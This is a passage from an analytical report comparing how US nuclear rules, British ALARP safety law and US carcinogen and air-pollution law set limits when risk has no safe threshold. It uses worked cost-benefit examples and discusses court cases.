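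The NRC objects more to how people apply ALARA than to the principle. Nobody can tell when a dose is low enough, so enforcement can be selective or inconsistent. Plants differ widely in what they will spend to avert a person-rem, and most spend well above the NRC's own figure of $5,200. In the agency's account, the test of reasonableness had gradually become an expectation that plants should use any available way to reduce dose. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) describes the industry's main complaint similarly.

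The NRC considered explaining the rule to correct the misreading, but decided that an explanation would not settle the matter for good. Its experience since 2021 offers some support for that decision, because it had already stated that plants need not minimise doses, and by its own account the excessive caution continued.

However, that 2021 statement was only part of a reply to petitioners, and the NRC had stronger measures available. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former Environmental Protection Agency staff and appointees, opposes the proposal. Its *EPN Comments on Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) argues that the NRC could have kept ALARA and issued explicit stopping criteria, with matching instructions to inspectors. This seems right, especially since the NRC now plans to publish such a criterion as guidance for the new rule.

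When it announced the proposal, the NRC (2026) also said that ALARA can add cost "without a measurable safety benefit". This argument is weaker because, under the model the agency has kept, nearly any reduction in a small dose would prevent too few cancers to show up in statistics.

### The new steps

The NRC defines the graded approach as one in which protective measures increase as doses pass specific thresholds, to give reasonable assurance that nobody exceeds the limit. In its examples for workers, an employer must train anyone likely to receive more than 1 mSv (100 millirem) in a year and monitor the individual dose of anyone likely to receive more than 5 mSv (500 millirem). The annual limit is 50 mSv (5 rem).

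All three already exist in the current regulations. The main change is to what happens between them, where ALARA now applies at every dose.

| Expected dose in a year | Current rule | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Worker, above 1 mSv | Training, plus ALARA | Training |
| Worker, above 5 mSv | Individual monitoring, plus ALARA | Individual monitoring |
| Worker, any dose up to 50 mSv | Every reasonable effort to reduce it | Graded precautions, with a cost test as one accepted method |
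| Worker, above 50 mSv | Only as a special exposure, which no plant has used | Up to 100 mSv, using unspent allowance from earlier years |
| Public, below 0.25 mSv | ALARA | No analysis of further reductions |
| Public, 0.25 to 1 mSv | ALARA | Cost-benefit test |
| Public, above 1 mSv | Case-by-case approval, up to 5 mSv | Case-by-case approval, with no fixed maximum |

The cost test and the 0.25 mSv level for the public would appear in guidance, and a plant's operator could propose another way to comply. Under the test, the operator could decline any measure that costs more than, for example, $5,200 per person-rem averted.

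The proposal would let some workers receive more than 50 mSv in a year. A plant would add up five years of allowances, or 250 mSv, and subtract the worker's dose from the current year and the four before it. The worker could then receive what was left, up to a total of 100 mSv in one year, which is the limit ICRP recommends for five years. Minors and workers who have declared a pregnancy could not take part. The current rules already let a plant plan a special exposure of the same size, but none has done so since the option began in 1991, and the NRC thinks the paperwork puts them off.

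Plants now avoid such doses by adding shielding or splitting a job among more people, which the NRC says can cost more than the risk justifies. In the earlier valve example, the new option could let the plant send one specialist, who would receive 60 mSv, instead of splitting the work among five people.

To justify this, the NRC argues that annual limits "should not be viewed as demarcations of safety", because they are only a convenient way to control a worker's lifetime dose. The proposal also argues that reducing public doses below the limit is not in itself necessary for health and safety. The two claims are compatible only if "safety" means an acceptable level of risk rather than no risk.

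### Looser limits on releases

Plants also release small amounts of radioactive material into air and water. The current constraint on air emissions is 0.1 mSv (10 millirem) a year, calculated for a hypothetical neighbour with the highest plausible exposure. The NRC would raise it to 0.25 mSv and apply the same figure to releases from reactors. A plant at or above the new level would have to report its releases every year and consider corrective measures that pass the cost test. If none passed, the plant could propose a higher constraint below the public limit of 1 mSv.

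The NRC calculated the added risk of fatal cancer for someone who received the full dose every year for 70 years. The risk is 3.5 in 10,000 at 0.1 mSv a year and about 8.7 in 10,000 at 0.25 mSv. The agency calls both a small fraction of the 2,000 in 10,000 who die of cancer anyway. The Environmental Protection Network replies that the background rate is irrelevant, since the question is how much extra risk a business may impose on people who have not agreed to it. It adds that the EPA considered 0.25 mSv when it set its standard in 1989 and rejected it as too high.

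At the August meeting a member of the public asked whether the regulator would simply ignore doses below the new figure. David Garmon, an NRC staff member, said it would not, and Nuclear News quotes him as saying that plants would have to monitor and record their releases "down to zero". So the NRC could still find out about small releases, but below 0.25 mSv a plant would not have to look for ways to reduce them.

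### A worker and a neighbour under both rules

Suppose a plant expects a welder to receive 12 mSv this year. Under either rule, the plant must train the welder and monitor the dose. It could also buy a lead blanket for $1,500 or rent a robot for $8,000. Either would spare the welder 5 mSv (half a rem), which the NRC values at $2,600.

ALARA, properly applied, requires the blanket but not the robot. A cautious manager may rent the robot anyway, because he can't be certain that an inspector would accept a refusal. The NRC wants to stop this kind of spending. Under its proposal, the manager could cite the $5,200 figure and decline.

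The blanket is a less clear case. A plant that used the cost test would buy it. But the regulation itself would require only precautions that keep workers within the 50 mSv limit, and a plant could argue that 12 mSv is already far enough below it.

The plant whose 1,000 neighbours each received 0.5 mSv a year could fit a $20,000 filter. That dose is above the proposal's 0.25 mSv, so a plant following the guidance would do the calculation and fit the filter. If each neighbour instead received 0.2 mSv a year, the collective dose would be 20 person-rem a year, valued at $104,000, and a filter that removed most of it would still easily pass the test. ALARA would require the filter, but under the proposal the plant would not have to consider it.

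The loss in this example is small. LNT predicts about one death per century from those 20 person-rem a year, and most neighbours of a real plant would receive far less than the hypothetical person used in the calculation. But the filter is cheap, and the plant would leave it out only because the dose fell below a set level.

### Would doses rise toward the limits?

Critics fear that without ALARA, doses could gradually rise toward the limits. According to McDermott, the NRC responds that the limits are well below the levels associated with health effects, and that the remaining rules and industry practice will continue to protect people. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected no major changes at existing large reactors. Nieh's *Modern Regulation for a New Nuclear Era* describes the proposal as replacing an "open-ended expectation" of ever lower doses with clear requirements, without lowering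 safety standards.

The claim about health effects is hard to reconcile with the linear model. At ICRP's risk figure, one year at the worker limit carries a one-in-400 chance of fatal cancer. Two or three such years would bring a worker's total dose above 100 mSv, within the range where studies of nuclear workers have found extra cancers.

Existing plants may well carry on as before, since they have trained staff and working programmes, and the proposal would let them keep both. Designers of new reactors, however, could plan from the start for less shielding. The NRC reports that workers rarely receive even a small fraction of the limit, and credits this to efforts that plants "generally founded on ALARA practices". If that is correct, past low doses are not good evidence that doses will stay low without the duty.

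The new option to draw on unused dose allowances would also weaken plants' business reason to keep doses low, since a skilled worker could keep working past the annual limit.

The calculated dose can also change while the real exposure stays the same. The proposal would let plants use newer calculation methods, one of which generally gives doses about 30% lower for the same gamma or neutron radiation. As the Environmental Protection Network points out, a plant that switched to it could expose people to over 42% more radiation and record the same dose. The newer method may be more accurate, but the switch would still loosen the limit without changing its number.

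The network mainly objects that the NRC has not estimated the harm. The agency's draft analysis lists the higher exposures it would allow among the *benefits* of the rule, and describes their health effects as "of unknown magnitude" but probably minimal. The former EPA staff argue that if the NRC accepts LNT, it must count the extra cancers that LNT predicts.

The NRC expects the rule to save about $10.5 million a year, of which about $9.5 million would go to industry and the rest to regulators. At $5,200 per person-rem, an increase of about 2,000 person-rem a year would cancel out that saving. Under LNT, a collective dose of that size would cause about one death a year. Unless the savings that the NRC could not quantify are large, this rough calculation implies that the proposal passes the agency's own test only if it raises the national total by less than about 2,000 person-rem a year.

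The Environmental Protection Network calculates that the rule would save the industry about $560 for each of more than 17,000 licences, and doubts that this would bring about a nuclear revival. The NRC bases its case more on faster design and licensing of new reactors, but it has not quantified that benefit.

### Steps on a curve that has none

None of the NRC's steps comes from the dose-response curve. The 1 mSv level for training equals the public limit, the 5 mSv level for monitoring is a tenth of the worker limit, and the 0.25 mSv level for analysis is a quarter of the public limit. The agency chose steps because people can tell when they apply. An inspector can check whether a worker who was likely to receive 6 mSv had a monitor, but has to second-guess a plant's managers to decide whether they made "every reasonable effort".

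A regulator can therefore believe that risk is continuous and still prefer steps. These steps also do little harm if they are slightly misplaced, because a plant that crosses one has to run a training course or do a calculation, whereas a driver in one of Kolber's criminal cases may face an extra decade in prison.

But the NRC has not applied the reasoning consistently. It would delete a rule that caps radiation outside a site's restricted area at 0.02 mSv in any one hour, because it considers the annual limit sufficient. The Environmental Protection Network objects that an inspector can measure an hourly dose directly, while an annual dose depends on assumptions about where people stand and for how long.

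The steps for workers also leave a wide gap. The NRC's examples include no further step between 5 and 50 mSv, a tenfold increase in dose. Within that range, protection would depend mostly on the cost test. The test applies the same officially set price to every person-rem, which makes it a smooth rule, as ALARA was meant to be, but with an official number.

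## British safety law: risk as low as reasonably practicable

British employers owe a continuous duty like ALARA in nearly every kind of work, from using ladders to running reactors. They must protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and a risk reduced to that point is ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". On the usual reading, the duty is stricter than the cost test that the NRC proposes for radiation, because a British employer can refuse a precaution because of its cost only if that cost is grossly out of proportion to the harm prevented, not merely greater than it.

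### The mine owner's scales

The test comes from a lawsuit over a mining accident. The Coal Mines Act 1911 required owners to make the roof and sides of every underground travelling road secure. When a rockfall killed a miner, his widow sued the National Coal Board, the state body that ran Britain's mines. The Board was liable unless it could prove that preventing the breach was not reasonably practicable, according to CASCAIDr's summary (2017). The Court of Appeal found for the widow.

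In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), Lord Justice Asquith explained what such a proof involves. The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The owner may leave out the precaution only if the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk, "the risk being insignificant in relation to the sacrifice".

Parliament later built the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 around the same phrase. Section 2 protects employees, and section 3 protects anyone else the work might endanger. In a criminal trial, the prosecution must first prove that the employer exposed someone to a risk. Section 40 then makes the employer prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it could not reasonably have done more. This is sensible because the employer knows the plant and its costs far better than a prosecutor does. An employer who never considered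 a precaution will struggle to show that taking it would have been unreasonable.

Most employers follow established good practice, such as putting a guard on a saw, and never do a calculation. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act in most workplaces, expects a full demonstration only where work is too unusual for good practice to exist yet or where there is a risk of disaster, according to its *Expert guidance on risk management*.

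The European Commission thought the phrase "so far as is reasonably practicable" weakened workers' protection. A 1989 EU directive requires employers to ensure workers' safety in every aspect of their work, and it doesn't contain those words. The Commission took Britain to the European Court of Justice in 2005 and lost in June 2007. In *Commission of the European Communities v. United Kingdom* (2007), the court held that the directive did not make employers liable regardless of fault, and that the Commission had not shown that the British wording breached it.

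The Commission lost because it had not argued its case clearly enough or backed it with evidence, so the court never had to decide whether the British test was a good one (McDonald, *Being reasonable*, 2007). HSE's headline, *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), therefore slightly overstated the result.

### Three regions of risk

Asquith's test helps an employer decide whether to take a particular precaution, but it doesn't set a level above which a risk is too high to run at all, or one below which inspectors should spend their time elsewhere. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on the levels of risk that workers and the public should tolerate. HSE did so in 1988, and in 2001 extended the approach to all industries in *Reducing risks, protecting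 people*.

| Region | Worker's annual risk of death | Public's annual risk of death | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk or stop, save in exceptional cases |
| Tolerable | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000 | Reduce the risk until it is ALARP |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | Inspectors do not usually press for more |

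HSE took these borders from risks that people already ran. One in 1,000 was about the worst risk that any large group of British workers faced, in jobs such as deep-sea fishing. HSE set the upper border for the public ten times lower, close to the average annual risk of dying on the roads at the time. The lower border, one in a million, is tiny next to the annual risk of dying from any cause, which averages about one in 100 over a lifetime. People accept risks close to this lower border from gas and electricity at home.

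The borders between regions are guidelines. They apply to a person's total risk from work, so a plant with several hazards can't let each one reach the upper border. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* adds that the regions cover all risks, including those that can't be quantified. An inspector has to judge which region an unquantified risk belongs in.

The legal duty applies even in the lowest region, so an employer must take a precaution that is cheap enough even if the risk is already below one in a million. The American proposal would end the duty for neighbours' doses below 0.25 mSv a year. At 0.2 mSv the risk is one in 100,000, which HSE would place well inside the tolerable region.

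### How gross is gross?

British law does not define gross disproportion. According to *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), people in the nuclear industry have usually interpreted it as a factor of 10 at the top of the tolerable region, falling to 1 at the bottom. An operator near the top may therefore refuse a precaution only if it costs more than ten times its benefit.

The same precaution prevents more harm at a riskier plant, and because the factor falls as risk falls, ALARP also gives each unit of that harm more weight there. The NRC's price per person-rem does not vary with the plant's risk.

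Suppose an explosion at a chemical plant would kill the five people in its control room. For simplicity, assume the same five people are always there. Engineers put the chance of an explosion at 1 in 2,000 a year, and an automatic shut-off valve would lower it to 1 in 10,000. The valve would prevent 5 × (1/2,000 − 1/10,000) = 0.002 deaths a year, or 0.05 over the plant's remaining 25 years. If the firm values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is £100,000, while the valve costs £400,000.

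| Factor | Most the firm must spend | Result for the £400,000 valve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | £100,000 | The firm may refuse it |
| 3 | £300,000 | The firm may refuse it |
| 10 | £1,000,000 | The firm must fit it |

An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject the valve, because it costs four times its benefit. But the operators' risk is one in 2,000, half the level HSE calls unacceptable. If the factor falls in a straight line from 10 at a risk of one in 1,000 to 1 at one in a million, it is about 5.5 for these operators. The valve costs less than 5.5 times its benefit, so the firm must fit it.

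With the valve in place, each operator's risk is one in 10,000. The firm could now build a blast wall that would save all five in an explosion. The wall would cost £100,000 and its benefit over 25 years would be worth £25,000, so it also costs four times its benefit. On the straight-line scale, the factor has dropped to about 1.9, and the firm may refuse to build the wall. But risk engineers often plot risk on a logarithmic scale, where one in 10,000 is two-thirds of the way up from one in a million to one in 1,000. A factor that rose evenly on that scale would be 7, and the firm would have to build the wall. The Act does not settle which scale is right.

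Some judges doubt that the disproportion has to be gross. In a 2011 case about factory workers' hearing loss, Lord Mance, a Supreme Court judge, called the phrase "an unjustified gloss on the statutory wording". According to Fingleton, lawyers disagree about whether his comment binds other courts. If he was right and the proper factor is 1, the firm can refuse both the valve and the wall.

### The safety case

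Inspectors often learn that an employer has taken too little care only after someone is hurt. That is too late for a reactor or an oil platform, so their operators must write a safety case, an argument, backed by evidence, that they know what could go wrong and have made the risk as low as reasonably practicable. Large chemical sites submit a similar document called a safety report. Offshore operators have needed a safety case since the early 1990s, after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. They may not run a platform until the regulator has accepted the case.

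The operator has to identify the hazards, choose the precautions and explain why it rejected others. An inspector then looks for gaps, for example by asking whether a rejected option was really so expensive or whether a similar plant does better. HSE's *HID's approach to 'as low as reasonably practicable' (ALARP) decisions* (2025) says inspectors should take the same approach when they assess the operator's documents as when they enforce the law.

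The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives its inspectors nine numerical targets, each with an upper and a lower level. Two of the upper levels are the legal dose limits, 20 mSv a year for workers and 1 mSv for the public. At ICRP's risk figure, 20 mSv corresponds exactly to HSE's border of one in 1,000. If a plant exceeds an upper level, ONR considers shutting it down or restricting its work. If a plant is below the lower level, ONR doesn't think it worth an inspector's time to ask for more, but the operator must still make any improvement that is reasonably practicable. ONR accepts cost-benefit analysis only as part of the argument.

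### The 2025 review: a duty that only tightens

In November 2025 a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton reported to the prime minister on why British nuclear projects cost so much. Its complaint about ALARP closely resembles the NRC's about ALARA. The taskforce wrote that the principle sometimes works as a "ratchet", because operators and inspectors focus on "as low as" and neglect "reasonably practicable".

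Standards ratchet up when a new plant adopts a better precaution. Inspectors start to cite it as good practice, operators treat good practice as compulsory, and the precaution becomes part of the minimum for the next design. Operators could object, but they often expect adding a precaution to take less effort than justifying its absence. Fingleton also found that most ALARP arguments in the nuclear industry are qualitative, so an operator who wants to refuse often has no figures to support its case.

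The taskforce's best example concerns a boiling water reactor that Hitachi-GE submitted for British approval. Some inspectors objected to how high its cranes would lift spent fuel and cited a 30-centimetre limit from Sizewell B, a reactor with a fundamentally different design. One suggested alternative needed a 230-metre ramp structure. ONR accepted the original design after much delay and expense.

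The same company also added expensive filters that reduced exposure by one ten-thousandth of the legal dose limit. If that means the public limit of 1 mSv, the filters lowered an exposed person's annual risk of fatal cancer by about five in a billion. Adding them was probably absurd, but Fingleton doesn't give the cost or the number of people exposed, and Asquith's comparison requires both.

The taskforce also attacked ONR's lower level for public exposure. ONR derived it by dividing HSE's one in a million by the 5% per sievert of the linear model:

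0.000001 ÷ 0.05 = 0.00002 Sv, or 0.02 mSv a year.

The average person in Britain receives more than a hundred times this dose each year, mostly from natural background radiation and medical procedures, and a single transatlantic flight adds about 0.08 mSv. Fingleton concludes that the level is far too strict. ONR's defenders reply, correctly, that the level is only a guide to when inspectors should stop, but Fingleton answers that operators and inspectors both treat it as a target. He has some evidence that ONR's levels follow industry practice instead of risk. The 2006 update to ONR's principles lowered the dose targets because average doses had fallen, although estimates of the danger had hardly changed.

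The comparison with background radiation is less convincing. People can't avoid most of their background dose, and under the linear model it isn't harmless. ONR's level is low because it corresponds to a risk of one in a million, which is very small. Anyone who wants a higher level while keeping the linear model has to accept a larger risk as negligible. For example, ICRP and British health officials recommend planning for at most 0.3 mSv a year from a single source, and the risk at that dose is 15 in a million.

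Fingleton recommended that ministers, not regulators, define which risks are tolerable. Regulators would then treat any risk at or below the broadly acceptable level as ALARP unless there were "strong and compelling reasons" not to. He also wanted to replace the gross disproportion test with a proportionality test that would take account of whether a precaution might prevent a desirable activity.

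### Replies and the government's plan

ONR had told the taskforce that 72% of stakeholders considered it proportionate in a 2024 survey with 150 responses. Fingleton's complaint was partly that operators accept excessive demands too readily, so the survey doesn't refute him. By April 2026 ONR largely agreed with him. Paul Fyfe, one of its directors, told the Energy Security and Net Zero Committee in *Revisiting the nuclear roadmap* (2026) that an earlier survey of ONR's own culture had found staff looking for perfection when something less would do. He expected to cut ONR's guidance by 30% to 40%, but saw no reason to lower safety standards.

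In Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026), Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex argue that the reforms are based on assumptions, understate safety risks and lack any comparison of nuclear power with cheaper, faster alternatives. That comparison matters because Fingleton wants ministers to count the gas that Britain burns while it waits for reactors. If wind farms could replace the gas sooner, delaying a reactor would do less harm than he supposes. The evidence behind his case studies is also hard to check because the taskforce gave no references for it, partly so that people would speak openly.

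The government accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle, but its plan is more cautious than the taskforce's. *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) keeps the linear model, the dose limits and HSE's three regions, and promises an expert panel to define the regions for nuclear work by June 2026. It also promises to define "grossly disproportionate" in law, whereas Fingleton would have abolished the test. Britain therefore plans to keep its duty and clarify the terms, although the NRC proposed deleting the duty in its own rules.

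Like the NRC, however, the government overstates its case when it says that the 0.02 mSv level leads to safety upgrades "where there are no health benefits". Under the linear model, those upgrades have small health benefits.

A new definition could also affect factories and building sites, because the 1974 Act covers them. Nail (2025), in *A proportionate approach to Health & Safety risk*, expected important consequences well beyond the nuclear industry. According to the minutes of DESNZ's *NGO Forum* (2026), campaigners asked in May 2026 what "proportionate" meant, and officials said it had no definition yet and they were still studying the effects on other sectors.

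The risk definitions were more than 90 days late by the end of September, according to an analysis by the Centre for British Progress, a think tank (Wangmo, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, 2026). Meanwhile, ONR had closed its consultation on new assessment principles, which it expected to publish in December (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles*, 2026). Fingleton had intended the definitions to come first and the guidance to be based on them.

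### What the duty depends on

ALARP requires weighing the cost of a precaution against the reduction in risk, so someone must be able to estimate the risk. In the valve example, engineers put the chance of an explosion at one in 2,000 without the valve and one in 10,000 with it. If both figures were ten times too high, the valve would cost 40 times its benefit, and it would not be required even if employers had to spend up to 10 times the benefit. Most employers can avoid these calculations by following good practice, but only because other people have already learned which precautions work.

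ALARP also depends on there being a precaution to take, such as the roof props the Coal Board could have installed. If nobody knows how to make an activity safer, the only way to reduce the risk is to do less of it, and ALARP seldom requires that when the risk is below the unacceptable region. A precaution that suits one kind of plant can be wrong for another, as Hitachi-GE found with the crane limit.

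The standard relies on judgment, so how well it works depends on the skill of the people who apply it. Fingleton found that operators without enough in-house expertise treat ONR's guidance as a rulebook, which defeats the purpose of a flexible duty. Regulators also need experts and compete with industry to hire them. Andy Mayall of the Environment Agency, which regulates radioactive waste in England, told the parliamentary committee that the agency was already struggling to recruit people with the right skills.

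Finally, inspectors and operators learn from accidents small enough to survive. Employers must report serious injuries and dangerous occurrences, under rules that HSE began to review in 2026 (Watson Farley & Williams, *RIDDOR 2013 Reform*, 2026). *Sellafield safety incidents revealed in new ONR report* (Shield, 2026) lists several near misses from a single half-year at Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England. Lead shielding blocks fell about six metres. A breathing-air compressor failed during work in air-fed suits, the back-up supply also failed, and the workers had to evacuate.

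A report like that gives engineers a reason to revise their estimate of how often both air supplies fail together. They estimate the chance of a reactor accident in much the same way, by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and people, because accidents are too rare to count. The method works as long as a disaster begins with the kinds of failure they have already seen.

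## Carcinogens and air pollution in US law: choosing a number when no level is safe

British safety law mostly leaves whoever creates a risk to judge how far to reduce it. American laws on carcinogens and air pollution more often require an agency to set a numerical limit, which industry or campaigners then challenge in court. For most carcinogens, agencies assume, as radiation regulators do, that risk falls in proportion to dose and reaches zero only at zero dose, so they can't base the limit on a safe level above zero. Congress has given agencies several different instructions on where to set limits, the strictest of which was to set them at zero.

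### The Delaney Clause: no trace allowed

In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that causes cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. It passed similar bans for colour additives and for drugs given to livestock, and all three are called the Delaney Clause. Cooper, who was chief counsel of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that had to enforce the bans, explains them in *Stretching Delaney Till It Breaks*.

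A ban at zero depends on what chemists can detect. As their instruments improved, they found traces of more substances in food, and wider animal testing showed that more of those substances caused tumours. The clause for livestock drugs let farmers use a carcinogenic drug if an approved test found no residue in the meat. The FDA wanted to read "no residue" as "no significant risk", but the Justice Department rejected that reading in its *Memorandum Opinion for the Assistant Administrator and General Counsel* (1995). Any residue of concern that the test detected counted, however small the danger, so a better test could make the same meat illegal.

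The FDA also tried to exempt risks that were *de minimis*, meaning too small to regulate. It set the line at a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million and approved two dyes that fell below it. Cane's *Public Citizen v. Young* gives the risks as one in nine million for Red No. 19 and one in 19 billion for Orange No. 17. If all of the about 240 million people then in the United States had used the orange dye for life, there would have been roughly one chance in 80 of a single extra cancer. In 1987 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reluctantly ruled that the clause had no such exception.

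The law let regulators permit residues of a carcinogenic pesticide on raw crops but seemed to forbid them in processed food, so a residue that was legal on a tomato could be illegal in ketchup. Congress removed this conflict in 1996. According to Turner (2011), it left the Delaney Clause alone but put pesticide residues in both raw and processed food under a new standard that allows a cancer risk of no more than one in a million.

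### Benzene and the "significant risk" test

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) was almost as strict about workplace carcinogens. It presumed that no exposure was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and set each limit as low as industry could feasibly go. In 1978 it cut the limit for benzene, an ingredient of petrol that causes leukaemia at high exposures, from 10 parts per million of air to 1. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the new limit in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene decision.

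The governing statute allowed only standards that were "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe workplaces. Justice Stevens, who wrote the main opinion, reasoned that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". OSHA therefore had to find that benzene at 10 parts per million posed a significant risk before it could set a lower limit. OSHA had not tried to make that finding, and when it proposed the rule, it asked the public whether 1 part per million was the lowest feasible limit, but not whether 10 was dangerous.

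Stevens gave two examples to explain what he meant by a significant risk. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant. But if regularly breathing petrol vapour had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being fatal, a reasonable person might well consider that risk significant. These risks differ by a factor of a million, and he left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. Only three of the nine justices signed this part of the opinion.

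OSHA might have met the test with its opponents' figures. An industry witness had testified that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. That is at most one death per 90,000 workers a year, or a risk of about one in 2,000 over a 45-year career, which is only half of Stevens's one in a thousand. OSHA dismissed the witness's estimate as too low but offered none of its own, because it thought the benefits were impossible to quantify precisely.

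*The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, a law-review comment from the following year, called the opinion "lengthy and confusing" and a major setback for the agency. OSHA set the limit at 1 part per million again in 1987, after the ruling had delayed it by most of a decade.

Once OSHA has shown a significant risk, it doesn't have to prove that each further cut is worth its cost, because the Supreme Court decided in 1981 that an instruction to do what is "feasible" does not require a cost-benefit test. Combined with the significant-risk requirement, this makes the law bumpy in Kolber's sense. OSHA can't set a limit to reduce a risk that falls just short of significant, but it can demand expensive controls if the risk is slightly higher.

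### Vinyl chloride: safe first, then an ample margin

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worked under a differently worded law, the Clean Air Act, which required it to limit hazardous pollutants to a level that gave "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". One of these pollutants was vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics. In 1976 the EPA required factories to use the best available control technology, which it expected to cut emissions by 95%.

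The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that a pollutant with no known safe level must be limited to zero. The EPA replied that it could require only the best available technology if a stricter limit would close an industry at a grossly disproportionate cost. The full D.C. Circuit rejected both positions in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987). Judge Bork was troubled that the EPA's lawyer had said in court that if a pollutant was known to do harm at 100 parts per million and the lowest feasible level was 99, the agency could set the limit at 99.

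Bork split the decision into two steps. The EPA must first decide what level of risk is acceptable, looking only at health. It may then set a lower limit to provide the ample margin of safety, and here it may weigh cost and technology. Bork wanted room for judgment partly because he distrusted the straight-line model. He wrote that it shows some risk at every level "because of the rules of arithmetic rather than because ...".

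The EPA had estimated that uncontrolled plants caused between less than one and 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living nearby. At the top of that range, the average resident's risk over 70 years is about three in 10,000, and a 95% cut would bring it to about 1.5 in 100,000. The EPA could have used these numbers, but it never decided whether either level of risk was acceptable.

It did so for benzene two years later. In *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989), the EPA presumed that a lifetime cancer risk of up to about one in 10,000 is acceptable for the most exposed person. To be cautious, it calculated this risk for someone who breathes the highest modelled concentration all day for 70 years. In the second step, it tried to bring as many people as possible below a risk of one in a million, taking cost into account. The EPA had considered simpler rules,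 such as a cap of one cancer case a year for each type of source, but concluded that no single measure was enough. A count of cases, like a collective dose, doesn't show how the risk is distributed among people.

The method led to different decisions for different sources. Vents at styrene plants posed a risk of two in 100,000 to the most exposed neighbour and were expected to cause one cancer every 300 years nationwide. More controls would have cost about $200,000 a year, or $60 million per cancer prevented, even if they had removed all of the remaining risk, which they would not have. The EPA therefore did not require them. It did require controls on benzene storage tanks, where the highest risk was between four in 100,000 and four in 10,000. Those controls reduced it to three in 100,000.

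Congress later changed the process so that the EPA first sets standards based on the best-performing controls and then, as the agency explained in a 2006 rule for chemical plants, checks whether the residual risk leaves an ample margin of safety.

The Breakthrough Institute recommends that the nuclear regulator adopt the Clean Air Act's risk standards too. This is hard to reconcile with its proposal to exempt radiation doses below 1 mSv. If the risk is 5% per sievert, 1 mSv a year for 70 years adds a risk of 3.5 in 1,000, which is 35 times what the EPA presumes acceptable.

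### Air standards that may not count cost

Unlike benzene from a single factory, ozone and fine particles reach nearly everyone. For such widespread pollutants, the Clean Air Act tells the EPA to set national limits "requisite to protect the public health" with an adequate margin of safety. When the agency tightened its limits for both pollutants in 1997, truckers, other businesses and several states sued. They argued that the EPA should have weighed the cost and that Congress had given it no principle for choosing a number.

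The lower court accepted the second argument. If these pollutants do some harm at every concentration, any limit above zero permits harm, and the EPA had not explained "how much is too much". In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled against the businesses on both points. It held that the statute unambiguously bars the EPA from considering cost when it sets these limits. It also read "requisite" to mean sufficient but no more than necessary, and held that the Constitution does not require Congress to be more exact.

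The ruling settled the constitutional question, but the complaint that the number is arbitrary is still a serious one. If each microgram removed from the air prevents some deaths, and regulators can't consider cost, it is hard to say why the limit should be 9 rather than 8. *Regulation under Uncertainty*, from the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, makes a similar point about the straight-line model, under which a lower limit always looks better if cost is ignored.

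Justice Breyer offered the best available answer in a separate opinion. The EPA can consider how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how uncertain the estimates are and what risks the public ordinarily tolerates. He noted that people call football equipment safe at a level of risk they would never accept in drinking water. But people probably tolerate football injuries because avoiding them would mean giving up football, which is a cost. If so, considering what risks the public tolerates can bring cost into the decision indirectly. Officials could not admit to weighing cost, because the Court added that proof they had done so secretly would be grounds for throwing out a standard.

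Breyer also gave a practical reason for leaving cost out, which is that estimates of a rule's cost are poor when the technology to meet it doesn't exist yet. In 1970, opponents of a 90% cut in car emissions warned that it could destroy the industry, but manufacturers then developed the catalytic converter. States also consider cost later, when they decide which polluters must cut emissions and by how much.

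### One carcinogen under five laws

Suppose lifetime exposure to one unit of a carcinogen adds a cancer risk of one in 100,000. Under the straight-line model, exposure to 200 units adds a risk of two in 1,000, and exposure to half a unit adds a risk of five in a million. The laws cover different products and places, but the example applies each of them to these two risks.

| Law | 200 units (2 in 1,000) | Half a unit (5 in a million) |
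|---|---|---|
| Delaney Clause | Ban | Ban |
| Pesticide standard of 1996 | Cut to a 2,000th | Cut to a fifth |
| Workplace law after the Benzene decision | Significant, so cut as far as feasible | OSHA must first show that it is significant |
| Clean Air Act, hazardous pollutants | Cut to about 10 units whatever the cost, then consider more | Acceptable, but cut further if the cost is reasonable |
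| Clean Air Act, national air standards | Almost certainly a lower limit, whatever the cost | EPA may accept it as trivial, but not because cuts are expensive |

All five laws restrict the higher exposure, though by very different amounts. At the lower exposure, the results range from a ban to possibly no action. The dose-response curve is the same in every row, so the differences come entirely from what Congress wrote and how judges interpreted it.

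### What happened to the value of cleaner air

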